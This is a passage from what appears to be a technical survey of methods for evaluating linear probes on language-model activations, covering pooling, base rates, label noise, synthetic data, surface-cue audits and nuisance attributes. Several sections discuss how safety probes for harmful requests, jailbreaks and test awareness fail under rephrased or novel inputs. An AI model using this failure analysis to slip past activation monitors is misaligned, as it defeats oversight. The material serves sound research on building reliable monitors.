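Averaging over tokens hides which ones carry the evidence. To probe for languages, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a random stretch of text from each document, and they note that the result can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. To tell the two apart, they had to record the activation at every token afterwards. Averaging also dilutes short signals. If one token in 1,000 scores +10 and the others score −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe classifies the feature as absent. The average also includes text unrelated to the label, which is why the survey skipped the first 50 tokens of source files, which often contain licences and other boilerplate.

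"Max pooling" can mean two operations. The first takes the maximum of each entry of the activation vector over all tokens. This is reasonable for neurons or SAE latents, since a single entry may mean something by itself. For the residual stream, it combines entries from different tokens into a vector the model never computed, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly. The second scores each token and keeps the highest score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a version of this to avoid diluting the signal when only a small part of a long text is harmful.

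Scoring a text by its highest token score doesn't show how much of the text has the feature, and it makes false positives more likely in longer texts. If each ordinary token has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false positive. A probe also has to work at the token positions where it is used. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, scored every token with them and kept the maximum. In every case, the AUROC was lower than with the last token alone. This suggests that these directions don't transfer to other positions, but a direction fitted on all tokens might still have done well.

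No method is best for every feature. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested all three methods on sentences about environmental, social and governance matters. Using the last token worked best on the environmental task, while max pooling worked best on the social and governance tasks.

The choice of tokens can even change which type of probe seems better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the maximum over all tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights. Most of the apparent gain came from reading more tokens, so a fair comparison has to give both types of probe that option.

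### Rare features and base rates

Datasets usually contain a much higher proportion of positives than ordinary text does. This is convenient for training, but it makes the scores higher than they would be in use. Suppose a probe has a recall of 0.95 and flags 2% of negatives. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it produces 950 true positives and 20 false ones, so precision is 0.98 and F1 is 0.96.

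Now suppose the feature occurs once in 1,000 tokens. A million tokens contain 1,000 positives, of which the probe catches 950, and 999,000 negatives, of which it flags 19,980. Precision is 950 / 20,930, or 4.5%, and F1 is 0.09. In general, with base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Even 50% precision here would require cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to just under 0.1%. A test set with 1,000 negatives is too small to measure such a rate, since it would produce only about one false positive on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no false positives.

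The negatives used to measure the false-positive rate should be random text. If half of them are deliberately difficult, the measured rate will be higher than the rate on ordinary text. If they all come from a few chosen categories, it could be too high or too low. A researcher who has a separate rate for each group can weight the rates by how common each group is in ordinary text, then apply the formula.

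Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, even though more than half of its activations were on section titles. If a paper has 10,000 tokens, with 15 in its title and 20 in its section titles, a random sample of 1,000 non-title tokens would include about two from section titles. A neuron that fires on every token in both kinds of title would have a precision of 0.998 on that sample combined with 1,000 title tokens. On the full paper, its precision would be only 0.43, because 15 of its 35 activations would be on the paper's title.

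Looking at the raw number of activations in whole documents solved this problem. More random negatives would not have, because section titles would still be a tiny fraction of them. After seeing the raw counts, the researcher can add section titles as near negatives, or conclude that the neuron responds to titles in general and rename the feature.

Rarity is less of an obstacle to training. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that very few positives may be enough if there are many negatives. One of its test tasks was spam detection, which is fairly easy for current models, so subtler features may need more positives.

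### Label errors

The CoLA audit mentioned earlier began with an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels looked ungrammatical, and an ordinary logistic probe found similar cases. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the labels. The models rejected 25% of them, compared with 13% for native speakers.

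The gap between these figures changes how any score on this dataset should be interpreted. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the classes are balanced, a perfect probe has an accuracy of 1 − e. Its AUROC is also 1 − e. It correctly orders the (1 − e)² of pairs in which both labels are right and half of the 2e(1 − e) in which one label is wrong, which adds up to 1 − e. The ceiling for CoLA is therefore 0.75 if the models' estimate is right and 0.87 if the native speakers' is. The latent's AUROC of 0.76 is about as high as a score can be under the first ceiling, but leaves a lot of room for improvement under the second.

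Real errors are seldom random, though. When several people share a name in the Wikidata datasets, Gurnee and colleagues used the one with the most recorded properties, so any resulting errors fall mainly on less famous people. A probe can learn a systematic error like this and score above the ceiling, but its high score then partly measures agreement with the mistakes.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label. The single latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came next, and logistic regression on the raw activations was clearly the worst. This ranking is weak evidence that the latent tracks grammar better, because classifiers trained on the original labels tend to reproduce them, and the test used only sentences where those labels looked wrong. On a general sample scored with the vote's labels, all three classifiers had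 about the same accuracy.

A human check should cover a random sample of labels. Rechecking only the examples where the probe and the label disagree can raise the probe's score but never lower it, because this misses the examples where both are wrong.

### Examples written by a language model

For many features no labelled text exists, and researchers now often have a language model write it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They worked in these steps:

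1. They took passages of one to three sentences from old books and filtered them down to 30,000 templates about people.
2. They wrote a definition of each concept and revised it over two or three rounds of labelling sample texts.
3. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative example for each template, copying its sentence structure. To vary the content, they changed the setting every five examples, from sports to politics to social media and so on.
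4. Another prompt relabelled all the examples, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels.
5. They removed pairs that named the concept, such as those containing "ambitious" or "aspire".

One template is "'I want the girls to understand this,' said Miss Anstice with decision." In the positive version, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and in the negative version, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. Each finished dataset has between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

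The quality of the labels is hard to judge from the reported figures. Four people labelled 397 examples for ambition, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Abdelwahab and colleagues then removed 37 examples on which people were unsure or divided, and the relabelling prompt matched the human labels on 98% of the rest. It would probably have done worse on the removed examples. For investigation and democracy, one person supplied the labels, and the prompt matched them 92% of the time.

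Matching the sentence structure did not remove differences in vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so word choice alone separates most of the examples. The instructions for the negatives probably contributed, because they asked for text with no relevance to the concept and ruled out even its opposite. A probe for ambition may therefore have learned to detect any talk of goals and success. Stories about lazy people, or about goals that someone else imposed, would have been a harder test.

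Longer texts gave better evidence that the model's processing matters. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. When they used the activations at the latest word, the average score rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. When they used a running average of all words so far instead, this pattern disappeared.

Generated examples can also be too similar to one another. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reviewed its model-written spam and found that some messages were near-copies. A thousand such examples contain much less information than a thousand distinct ones, and if copies end up in both the training and test sets, a probe can raise its score by memorising them.

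The number of examples a probe needs depends on how varied the feature is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three properties of conversations: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. To reach half of the possible improvement, the probes needed a median of 22 examples for each of the first two properties and 164 for instruction-following.

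The reason was that probes for instruction-following transfer less well between kinds of example. A probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.80 on the other kinds, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes conversations. Instruction-following was not harder to learn when the training and test examples were of the same kind, such as unjustified refusals. In that case, 7 to 11 examples were enough to get half the gain for all three properties. Extra kinds of example are therefore necessary for instruction-following but nearly redundant for high-stakes conversations. Checkervarty suggests tagging each generated example with its kind and measuring transfer between kinds directly, which requires no other data.

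### Splits that hold out entities or categories

Most studies divide their examples into training and test sets at random, which can put the same person, template or document in both. Suppose a name occurs in three sentences and 20% of sentences go to the test set. If one of the three is in the test set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The probe may then recognise the name without detecting the occupation. Splitting by name prevents this. Both halves of a matched pair should also stay in the same set.

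A stricter split holds out a whole subcategory. *MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept, but its splits would also suit probing. "Animals", for example, has six subcategories with about five animals each. Five splits leave out an entire subcategory, such as birds, and five leave out individual animals from all subcategories. A probe trained on owls and ducks may recognise an eagle because it has learned what birds have in common, whereas a probe trained without any birds would need something closer to a general feature for animals.

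The benchmark's main results average over all ten splits, so they don't show how much harder the category splits are. A probing survey should report results on the category splits separately from the rest. The negative test examples should also come from unseen categories. A test with unseen birds as positives and familiar vehicles as negatives measures recall on a new category but the false-positive rate on an old one.

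Each example describes an animal, such as a big cat with a mane, and stops just before its name. The label is the animal described, whether or not the model can identify it. Gemma-3-1B ranked the intended animal first in only 46.5% of cases, while the much larger Gemma-3-27B did so in 82.1%. If a probe for the specific animal scored lower on the smaller model, that might be because the model couldn't identify the animal.

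Translating the test examples is another way to hold out a kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Testing on a random split of the English data supports the claim that the latent detects an English phrase, but claiming that it detects the idea of a living room would also require the French test.

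## Finding surface cues in a probing dataset

A surface cue is a shallow property of a text that predicts the label without being the feature. Length, punctuation, topic, source, the last token or a single word can all be surface cues. Many get into a dataset because the positive and negative examples come from different sources. Tests of AI models, for instance, often have a recognisable format, which can raise the score of a probe meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested. Other cues naturally accompany the label. False answers from a language model tend to be longer than correct ones, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often detected them as well as much more elaborate methods did.

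If a cue occurs in a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives, a classifier that checks only for the cue has an AUROC of

(1 + a − b) / 2.

If 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives end in a full stop, checking for the full stop alone gives an AUROC of 0.75.

### Why activations carry surface cues

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information about a token often survives to the last layer, alongside information that attention brings in from earlier tokens. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes on the last layer's activations at a sentence's full stop identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Adi and colleagues recovered sentence length even from averaged word vectors. Topic, genre and formatting help to predict the next token, so a model is likely to track them too.

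Training a probe gives weight to whatever directions separate the labelled examples, whether they represent the feature or a surface cue. If a cue separates the examples as well as the feature does, the probe may rely on either or both. Testing on a random split won't show which it uses, because the test set contains the same cue.

### Three cases from the 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for cues by finding the SAE latents that best predicted each dataset's labels and checking what text they fired on. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. To reach that score, a latent that was only ever on or off would have to fire on 64 percentage points more of one group's texts than of the other's.

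The explanation was in the last token, the one the probes read. AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic probe had the same weakness: when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, punctuation got the highest scores. This is good evidence that the cue affects the probe, but to find out how well the probe would do without it, one would have to give all the texts the same kind of ending and train again.

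Another dataset labels headlines by whether they appeared during Barack Obama's presidency. Its best latent had an AUROC of 0.78, and GPT-4o described it as responding to "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". Kantamneni and colleagues call this latent apparently spurious, but the evidence is weaker than for the AI texts because it depends on GPT-4o's description, which could be wrong. For example, GPT-4o said the best latent for places in Italy responded to "names of researchers and scientific authors", when it responded to Italian things in general. Numbers can also be legitimate evidence of a date, since a headline that mentions 2012 probably appeared around then. Counting the digits in headlines from each period would show whether numbers are more common in one period, and reading the headlines would show whether the numbers are years.

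The AUROC of the "living room" latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the text was in French. Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected surface cues. They took the eight latents that best separated the two classes, used language models to describe them and rank their relevance, and dropped the less relevant ones, such as a latent for scientific equipment. Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised its AUROC on the French text by only 0.024. They then translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English. The problem was therefore the latent's dependence on English rather than surface cues in the dataset. Cleaning the English data would never have revealed this, because the latent did detect what the dataset was meant to test.

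### Tracing a toxicity probe back to single words

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced probe scores back to the parts of the model that produced them, working mainly with Gemma-2-2B. For toxicity they used ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with inoffensive rewrites. They took 5,000 sentences of each kind, held out 20%, and trained a mass-mean probe on the last token's activations at every layer. After a correction for correlated dimensions, the probe was 90.0% accurate at layer 22, where the average score of toxic sentences rose most steeply.

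The tracing worked in three steps:

1. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLPs' output using a small number of active latents.
2. For each of 100 prompts, they calculated which latents contributed to the probe's score.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts how far a prompt's score is from the probe's threshold, using only which latents are present.

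Two latents in the earliest layer accounted for most of the signal. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each fired in about half the prompts. When either fired, the predicted distance from the threshold shifted by more than 17 points, and without them it changed sign. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual distances was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. The probe's score therefore depends heavily on information about single words that is already available in the earliest layer. Palit and colleagues warn that high accuracy at a late layer may only mean that the residual stream has kept information from earlier layers.

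The paired sentences were chosen so that the probe couldn't rely on topical keywords, and they do hold the topic constant. But making a toxic sentence inoffensive mostly means replacing the rude words, so those words become the clearest difference between the classes.

For sentiment in film reviews, by contrast, the same kind of regression explained at most 23% of the variance in the probe's score, and only 8% at layer 21, the layer Palit and colleagues had chosen for that probe. The most informative latent fired about equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a review. They suggest that judging a review's sentiment requires combining information from the whole sentence, including negation and metaphor.

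This review latent is also the one they describe as responding to expletives and slurs, yet it was present in 87 of the 100 film-review prompts. Film reviews rarely contain slurs, so the description must be incomplete, and the toxicity probe may depend on something broader than a list of bad words. Switching off about 190 latents that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next-token prediction cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3. This confirms that the latents matter as a group, but it doesn't isolate the two lexical ones, so it doesn't settle whether the probe depends on something broader.

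### Audit step 1: train classifiers on the surface alone

The audit starts with classifiers that never see an activation. The most useful is usually a logistic classifier on weighted word counts, known as TF-IDF. In its basic form, each word in a text gets the value

count × ln(N / n),

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in 10 of 1,000 texts gets 4.6 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in all of them gets zero.

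*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) has a good set of such baselines for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. The four baselines use single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. The word and character-sequence classifiers are the same type as the probe and use the same data splits, and the probe is compared with the best baseline. By contrast, *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which predicts the proficiency level of language learners' essays, has a baseline that uses only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words, so it would miss any cue in the vocabulary.

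Two more baselines are worth adding. The first predicts a text's label from its last token, using the share of positives among training texts that end in the same token. Standard word-count software would have missed the cue in the AI-versus-human dataset because it discards punctuation and spaces. The second baseline is a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used it alongside word counts and 14 surface statistics. For features of single tokens, such as past tense, the equivalent baseline predicts the label from the token and its neighbours.

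### Audit step 2: compare them with the probe

In recent studies, the probe's results range from a clear win to a clear loss. Laubrock probed for AI authorship in short German chat messages. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) covers ten emotions, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) covers toxicity and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything in the world.

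| Feature | Source | Measure | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| AI authorship | Laubrock | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ten emotions | *From Encoding to Generation* | Accuracy | 55% | 64% |
| All three properties of a request | Choo and colleagues | Accuracy | 83–86% | 93–95% |

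Laubrock reports d′, a measure from signal detection theory. It converts to AUROC as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.83 is a median over models and training stages, and the best probes did as well as the word counts. The jailbreak and toxicity probes came from a different model and were transferred without new labels, so probes trained directly on the target model might do better.

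Even when a probe outperforms a baseline that uses only surface cues, those cues can account for most of its success. Guessing among the ten emotions would give 10% accuracy. Word counts achieve 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing, and the tokens' starting vectors do equally well.

If a probe only narrowly beats a word-count classifier, that is weak evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. The model has already learned that "idiot" and "moron" are similar, so a probe trained on examples of one can recognise the other, while a word-count classifier needs examples of both. A baseline trained on the model's starting vectors is a fairer comparison because it has the same advantage as the probe. Word-count classifiers also improve with more training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.67 with 25 labelled examples, 0.84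 with 500 and 0.90 with about 5,000. With a few hundred examples, such a baseline will understate how well vocabulary alone predicts the label.

### Audit step 3: read the ordinary text that scores highest

The next step is to run the probe over a large amount of general text and read the highest-scoring passages, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their 2.8 million tokens. This can reveal cues that nobody thought to build a baseline for, but the strongest cue may dominate the list and hide the others. SAE latents can help because they split the signal into parts one can inspect separately, though it's important to read the text that activates them as well as their automatic descriptions.

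It also helps to read the highest-scoring negatives and lowest-scoring positives in the test set. If the false positives all end in a full stop, the probe is probably using the full stop as a cue.

### Audit step 4: match or resample

Once a cue is known, the researcher can balance it across the classes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI texts end in a full stop, but only 300 of 1,000 human texts do. Keeping 300 texts with a full stop and 200 without from each class lowers the AUROC of the cue from 0.75 to 0.5, but discards half the data.

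Balancing only the test set shows how much an existing probe depends on the cue, while balancing the training set too shows whether a probe can succeed without it. In both cases, researchers should rerun the text-only classifiers, because the balanced data may contain other cues.

Length can be equalised by cutting or padding. Laubrock cut every chat message to its first 25 words and discarded shorter ones. *Rift* (2026) compared a model's activations when it was told to lie with its activations when it answered honestly. The lying prompts were longer, so *Rift* padded the honest ones with "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. A measure of how many directions the activations spread over was 49% higher for lies before the padding and 33% higher after it, so length accounted for about a third of the difference. In a probing dataset, this padding would add a new surface cue, because "Note:"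 would identify every honest prompt, so filler should go into both classes.

Matching is suitable for cues that don't matter in themselves, such as a trailing space, but an attribute with its own meaning, such as gender, needs more careful treatment.

### Audit step 5: change the wording, the language or the source

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how badly a probe with a nearly perfect score can fail this step. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with each class coming from a different dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets. Simple classifiers on words and word sequences mostly exceeded 95%, and probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98%. Wang and colleagues then changed the test data in four ways:

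- **New sources.** On harmful requests from two other datasets, probes for seven models caught between 0% and 43%.
- **Harmless content in the same structure.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the results as harmful.
- **Paraphrases.** When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless requests, the probes got 83% to 100% of them right.
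- **Alarming words in harmless questions.** On questions such as "How to kill a Python process", the false-positive rate was 40% to 80%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words. Their overall case is strong, but the paraphrase test is weaker than it looks. Such a test needs examples from both classes, and this one included only harmless requests. A probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would pass it, and the poor results on new sources suggest that these probes tended to do that.

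Their data can't establish their further claim that shallow learning is inherent to probing, because the two classes differed in source as well as harmfulness. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct, so the models could make the distinction. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments with prompt injections, better negatives greatly reduced false alarms with the same classifier, which also suggests that much of the problem comes from the data.

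Testing a probe on text from a new source can even reverse its ranking. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the typical AUROC in two Gemma models was about 0.37, so the probes tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Apparently, some properties that indicate AI writing in articles indicate human writing in chats. Probes trained on chats did somewhat better on the articles, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.73.

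The text-only classifiers should be scored on the same tests, because the comparison can show whether the probe detects something they don't. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* includes a toxicity test in which the toxic and harmless texts have similar vocabulary. The word-count classifier's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, while the probe's fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Another test removed every text containing any of the word-count classifier's 50 most predictive words. The classifier then scored 0.75 and the probe 0.97. This comparison is less fair, because it removes the words that the word-count classifier had learned to rely on most.

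Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the answer requires live data, but the request already contains the answer. The probes got all three properties right for 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers and 12.5% for guessing. The probes clearly had information that the other classifiers lacked. But they had scored above 90% on ordinary requests, so the misleading wording probably lowered their accuracy too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly reports that a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets.

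### What a strong surface baseline proves

If a text-only classifier is as accurate as the probe, the dataset can't support the claim that the probe detects anything beyond surface cues. The two may still get there in different ways. One way to check is to score the probe on the test examples that the text-only classifier gets wrong. A probe that relies on the same cues will get most of them wrong too, while a probe that is 90% accurate and makes unrelated errors will get about 90% of them right. Mislabelled examples tend to collect in this subset, so the labels need checking before anyone draws conclusions from a low score.

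A strong baseline also doesn't mean that the feature was a bad choice, because some features are lexical. A two-word phrase consists of its words, and the words and symbols in a source file largely determine its programming language. Jailbreaks may be nearly lexical in some datasets. When *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* removed all texts containing any of the 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaks were left in the test set. Length may be part of the reason, since a long prompt is more likely to contain a word from any such list. Lexical features can still be useful in a survey of how many neurons a model uses to store a feature, as in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, because the feature doesn't need to be hard to detect for that purpose.

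## Separating a feature from the attributes that accompany it

Many features tend to occur with other meaningful attributes. Restaurants with good service often have good food, and most nurses in collections of biographies are women. If a probe is meant to measure service quality or occupation, food quality and gender are nuisance attributes. A probe's nuisance sensitivity is how much its score changes when the nuisance attribute changes but the target feature stays the same.

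### Why AUROC misses the problem

In Klein's restaurant example, where T stands for good service and N for good food, the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + aN both have an AUROC of 1 for any a between 0 and 1. Klein adds three other measures. With a = 0.6, s₂ is 0 for texts with neither attribute, 0.6 for N alone, 1 for T alone and 1.6 for both, which gives these results:

- **Leakage** is how well the score ranks N among texts with the same T. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5, averaged over T = 0 and T = 1. Within each class, s₂ ranks N perfectly, so leakage is 0.5, the maximum.
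- **Conflict AUROC** is the AUROC for T on texts that have exactly one of the two attributes. Texts with T alone score 1 and texts with N alone score 0.6, so it is 1.
- **The edit effect** is the average change in score when an edit flips only N, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two T classes in data where T and N are unrelated. The change is 0.6 and the gap is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, so the effect is 0.6.

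| | s₁ = T | s₂ = T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for T | 1 | 1 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conflict AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Edit effect | 0 | 0.6 |

Only the edit effect measures the size of the dependence. The conflict test misses the dependence because 0.6N is too small to reverse the order of any pair. Conflict AUROC is 1 when a is below 1 and 0 when a is above 1. Even a useless score can pass the test, since −N also ranks T perfectly on these texts. Leakage can exaggerate a small dependence. With a = 0.01 it would still be 0.5, although changing N would shift the score by only 1% of the gap between classes.

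Real scores are noisy, which makes the conflict test more useful. If each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, conflict AUROC is 0.99 for s₁ and 0.83 for s₂. Noise also makes ordinary AUROC more misleading. If T and N agree in 90% of the texts, ordinary AUROC is 0.991 for s₁ and 0.997 for s₂, so anyone choosing by ordinary AUROC would pick s₂, the contaminated score.

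### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four pairs of target and nuisance. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts, half of which had the target. The target and nuisance were both present or both absent in 50%, 70% or 90% of these texts. (Klein calls these correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but 0.5 means no relationship, and 0.9 corresponds to an ordinary correlation coefficient of 0.8.) For each pair and model, Klein compared 70 standard probes from seven layers. These probes used class averages, logistic regression or a related linear method.

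Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Two language models then judged each original and its edit, without being told which text was the original or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models found that the target was unchanged, the nuisance had changed and the text was not seriously damaged. For product reviews, Klein used a word list instead of the models to check that the nuisance had changed. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms.

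The last two columns give the range of edit effects at a correlation of 0.9, among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
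| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

With Qwen, rewriting only the comments about the food moved the "service" score 54% to 83% of the way to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were more sensitive. Among probes with competitive accuracy, its rank correlation with the edit effect ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Edits to the service comments didn't distinguish the probes either, because all the best probes responded to them fully.

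The product reviews show that a probe's sensitivity to an accompanying attribute depends more on correlations in its own training data than on those in ordinary text. In the original data, negation is more common in negative reviews (64%, against 30% of positive ones), while words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in both. Yet when both attributes were equally correlated with sentiment in the training data, probes came to rely on the first person at least as much as on negation.

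Training on uncorrelated data mostly solved the problem. At 0.5, the average shift for the best probes was at most 0.08 on biographies and product reviews. On restaurant reviews with Qwen, it was still 0.02 to 0.28. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in this average, and the typical absolute change was 0.25.

Klein attributes this to an overlap between the model's directions for good service and good food, which have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. In artificial data with uncorrelated labels, increasing such an overlap raised the edit effect of standard probes by more than 0.8 but changed AUROC by at most 0.03.

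Klein also tested a practical remedy: choosing the probe with the highest conflict AUROC on development data. This requires nuisance labels but no edits. The table gives the edit effect of the chosen probe on test data at a correlation of 0.9, with the figure for Qwen first:

| | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict AUROC | Same, with erased probes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
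| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012. The last column adds 35 probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance direction, a technique discussed below. Since the gain comes with so little loss in AUROC, this choice should be the default in a survey that has nuisance labels.

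Klein names only one nuisance attribute per setting, so a probe that passes may still depend on something else. The largest effects were measured in a setting with 86 edits, where only nine Qwen probes qualified as equivalent. The filtering was also imperfect. Where human labels existed, 94% of the accepted edits matched them, but two other language models rated 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong. Making the filter stricter or looser changed the size of the effect on restaurant reviews but hardly changed the ranking of the probes. The study tested only linear probes on two mid-sized models, and no SAE latents.

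### Balancing the cells

The most direct remedy is a dataset in which the nuisance is equally common with and without the target. With 2,000 restaurant reviews, the two designs look like this:

| | Good food (0.9) | Bad food (0.9) | Good food (0.5) | Bad food (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Bad service | 100 | 900 | 500 | 500 |

In the 0.9 design, a probe that detects only good food is 90% accurate on service. In the 0.5 design it is 50% accurate.

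When the attributes usually occur together, balancing them means discarding many reviews or collecting many more. Cutting the 0.9 dataset down to equal cells leaves 400 reviews, while filling all four cells with 500 reviews each would take about 10,000 reviews from the same source. Giving more weight to the rare reviews is a compromise that gives roughly the precision of 720 evenly weighted ones. Each further nuisance doubles the number of cells, so five nuisances produce 64 cells, with an average of about 31 of the 2,000 reviews in each.

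Equal cell sizes also don't guarantee that a probe uses only the target feature. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can use a correlated attribute even when the target alone would give 100% accuracy. This happens whenever the attribute separates the examples closest to the boundary.

In a small example, each text has a target coordinate and a nuisance coordinate. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), so there is one text for each combination of class and nuisance sign. The target coordinate alone separates the classes, with a margin of 1 between the boundary and the nearest text. Adding the two coordinates gives scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2, with a margin of 1.41. A logistic probe trained for long enough without a penalty on its weights approaches the solution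 with the widest margin, so it will use the nuisance coordinate. Flipping the sign of that coordinate in the first text would then lower the text's score from 2 to 0, which is the classification threshold.

The counts are balanced here, but the nuisance attribute is still correlated with the feature among the hardest texts. It therefore helps to check how common the attribute is among the lowest-scoring positives and highest-scoring negatives, as well as in the whole dataset.

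### Minimal pairs and counterfactual edits

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in the target feature and as little else as possible. Any attribute the two texts share occurs equally often in both classes, even if nobody labelled it. This is a big advantage over balancing cells, which works only for labelled attributes.

A minimal pair can't control for anything that changes along with the target. In *BLiMP*'s pairs, for instance, the grammatical sentence is usually the more probable one. The two sentences may also differ in meaning. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, but the first is about several moons and the second seems to be about one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string the higher probability, presumably because people rarely write about several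 moons emerging. The researchers require the ungrammatical sentence to be a likely mistake in expressing the same message as the grammatical one, as with "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge".

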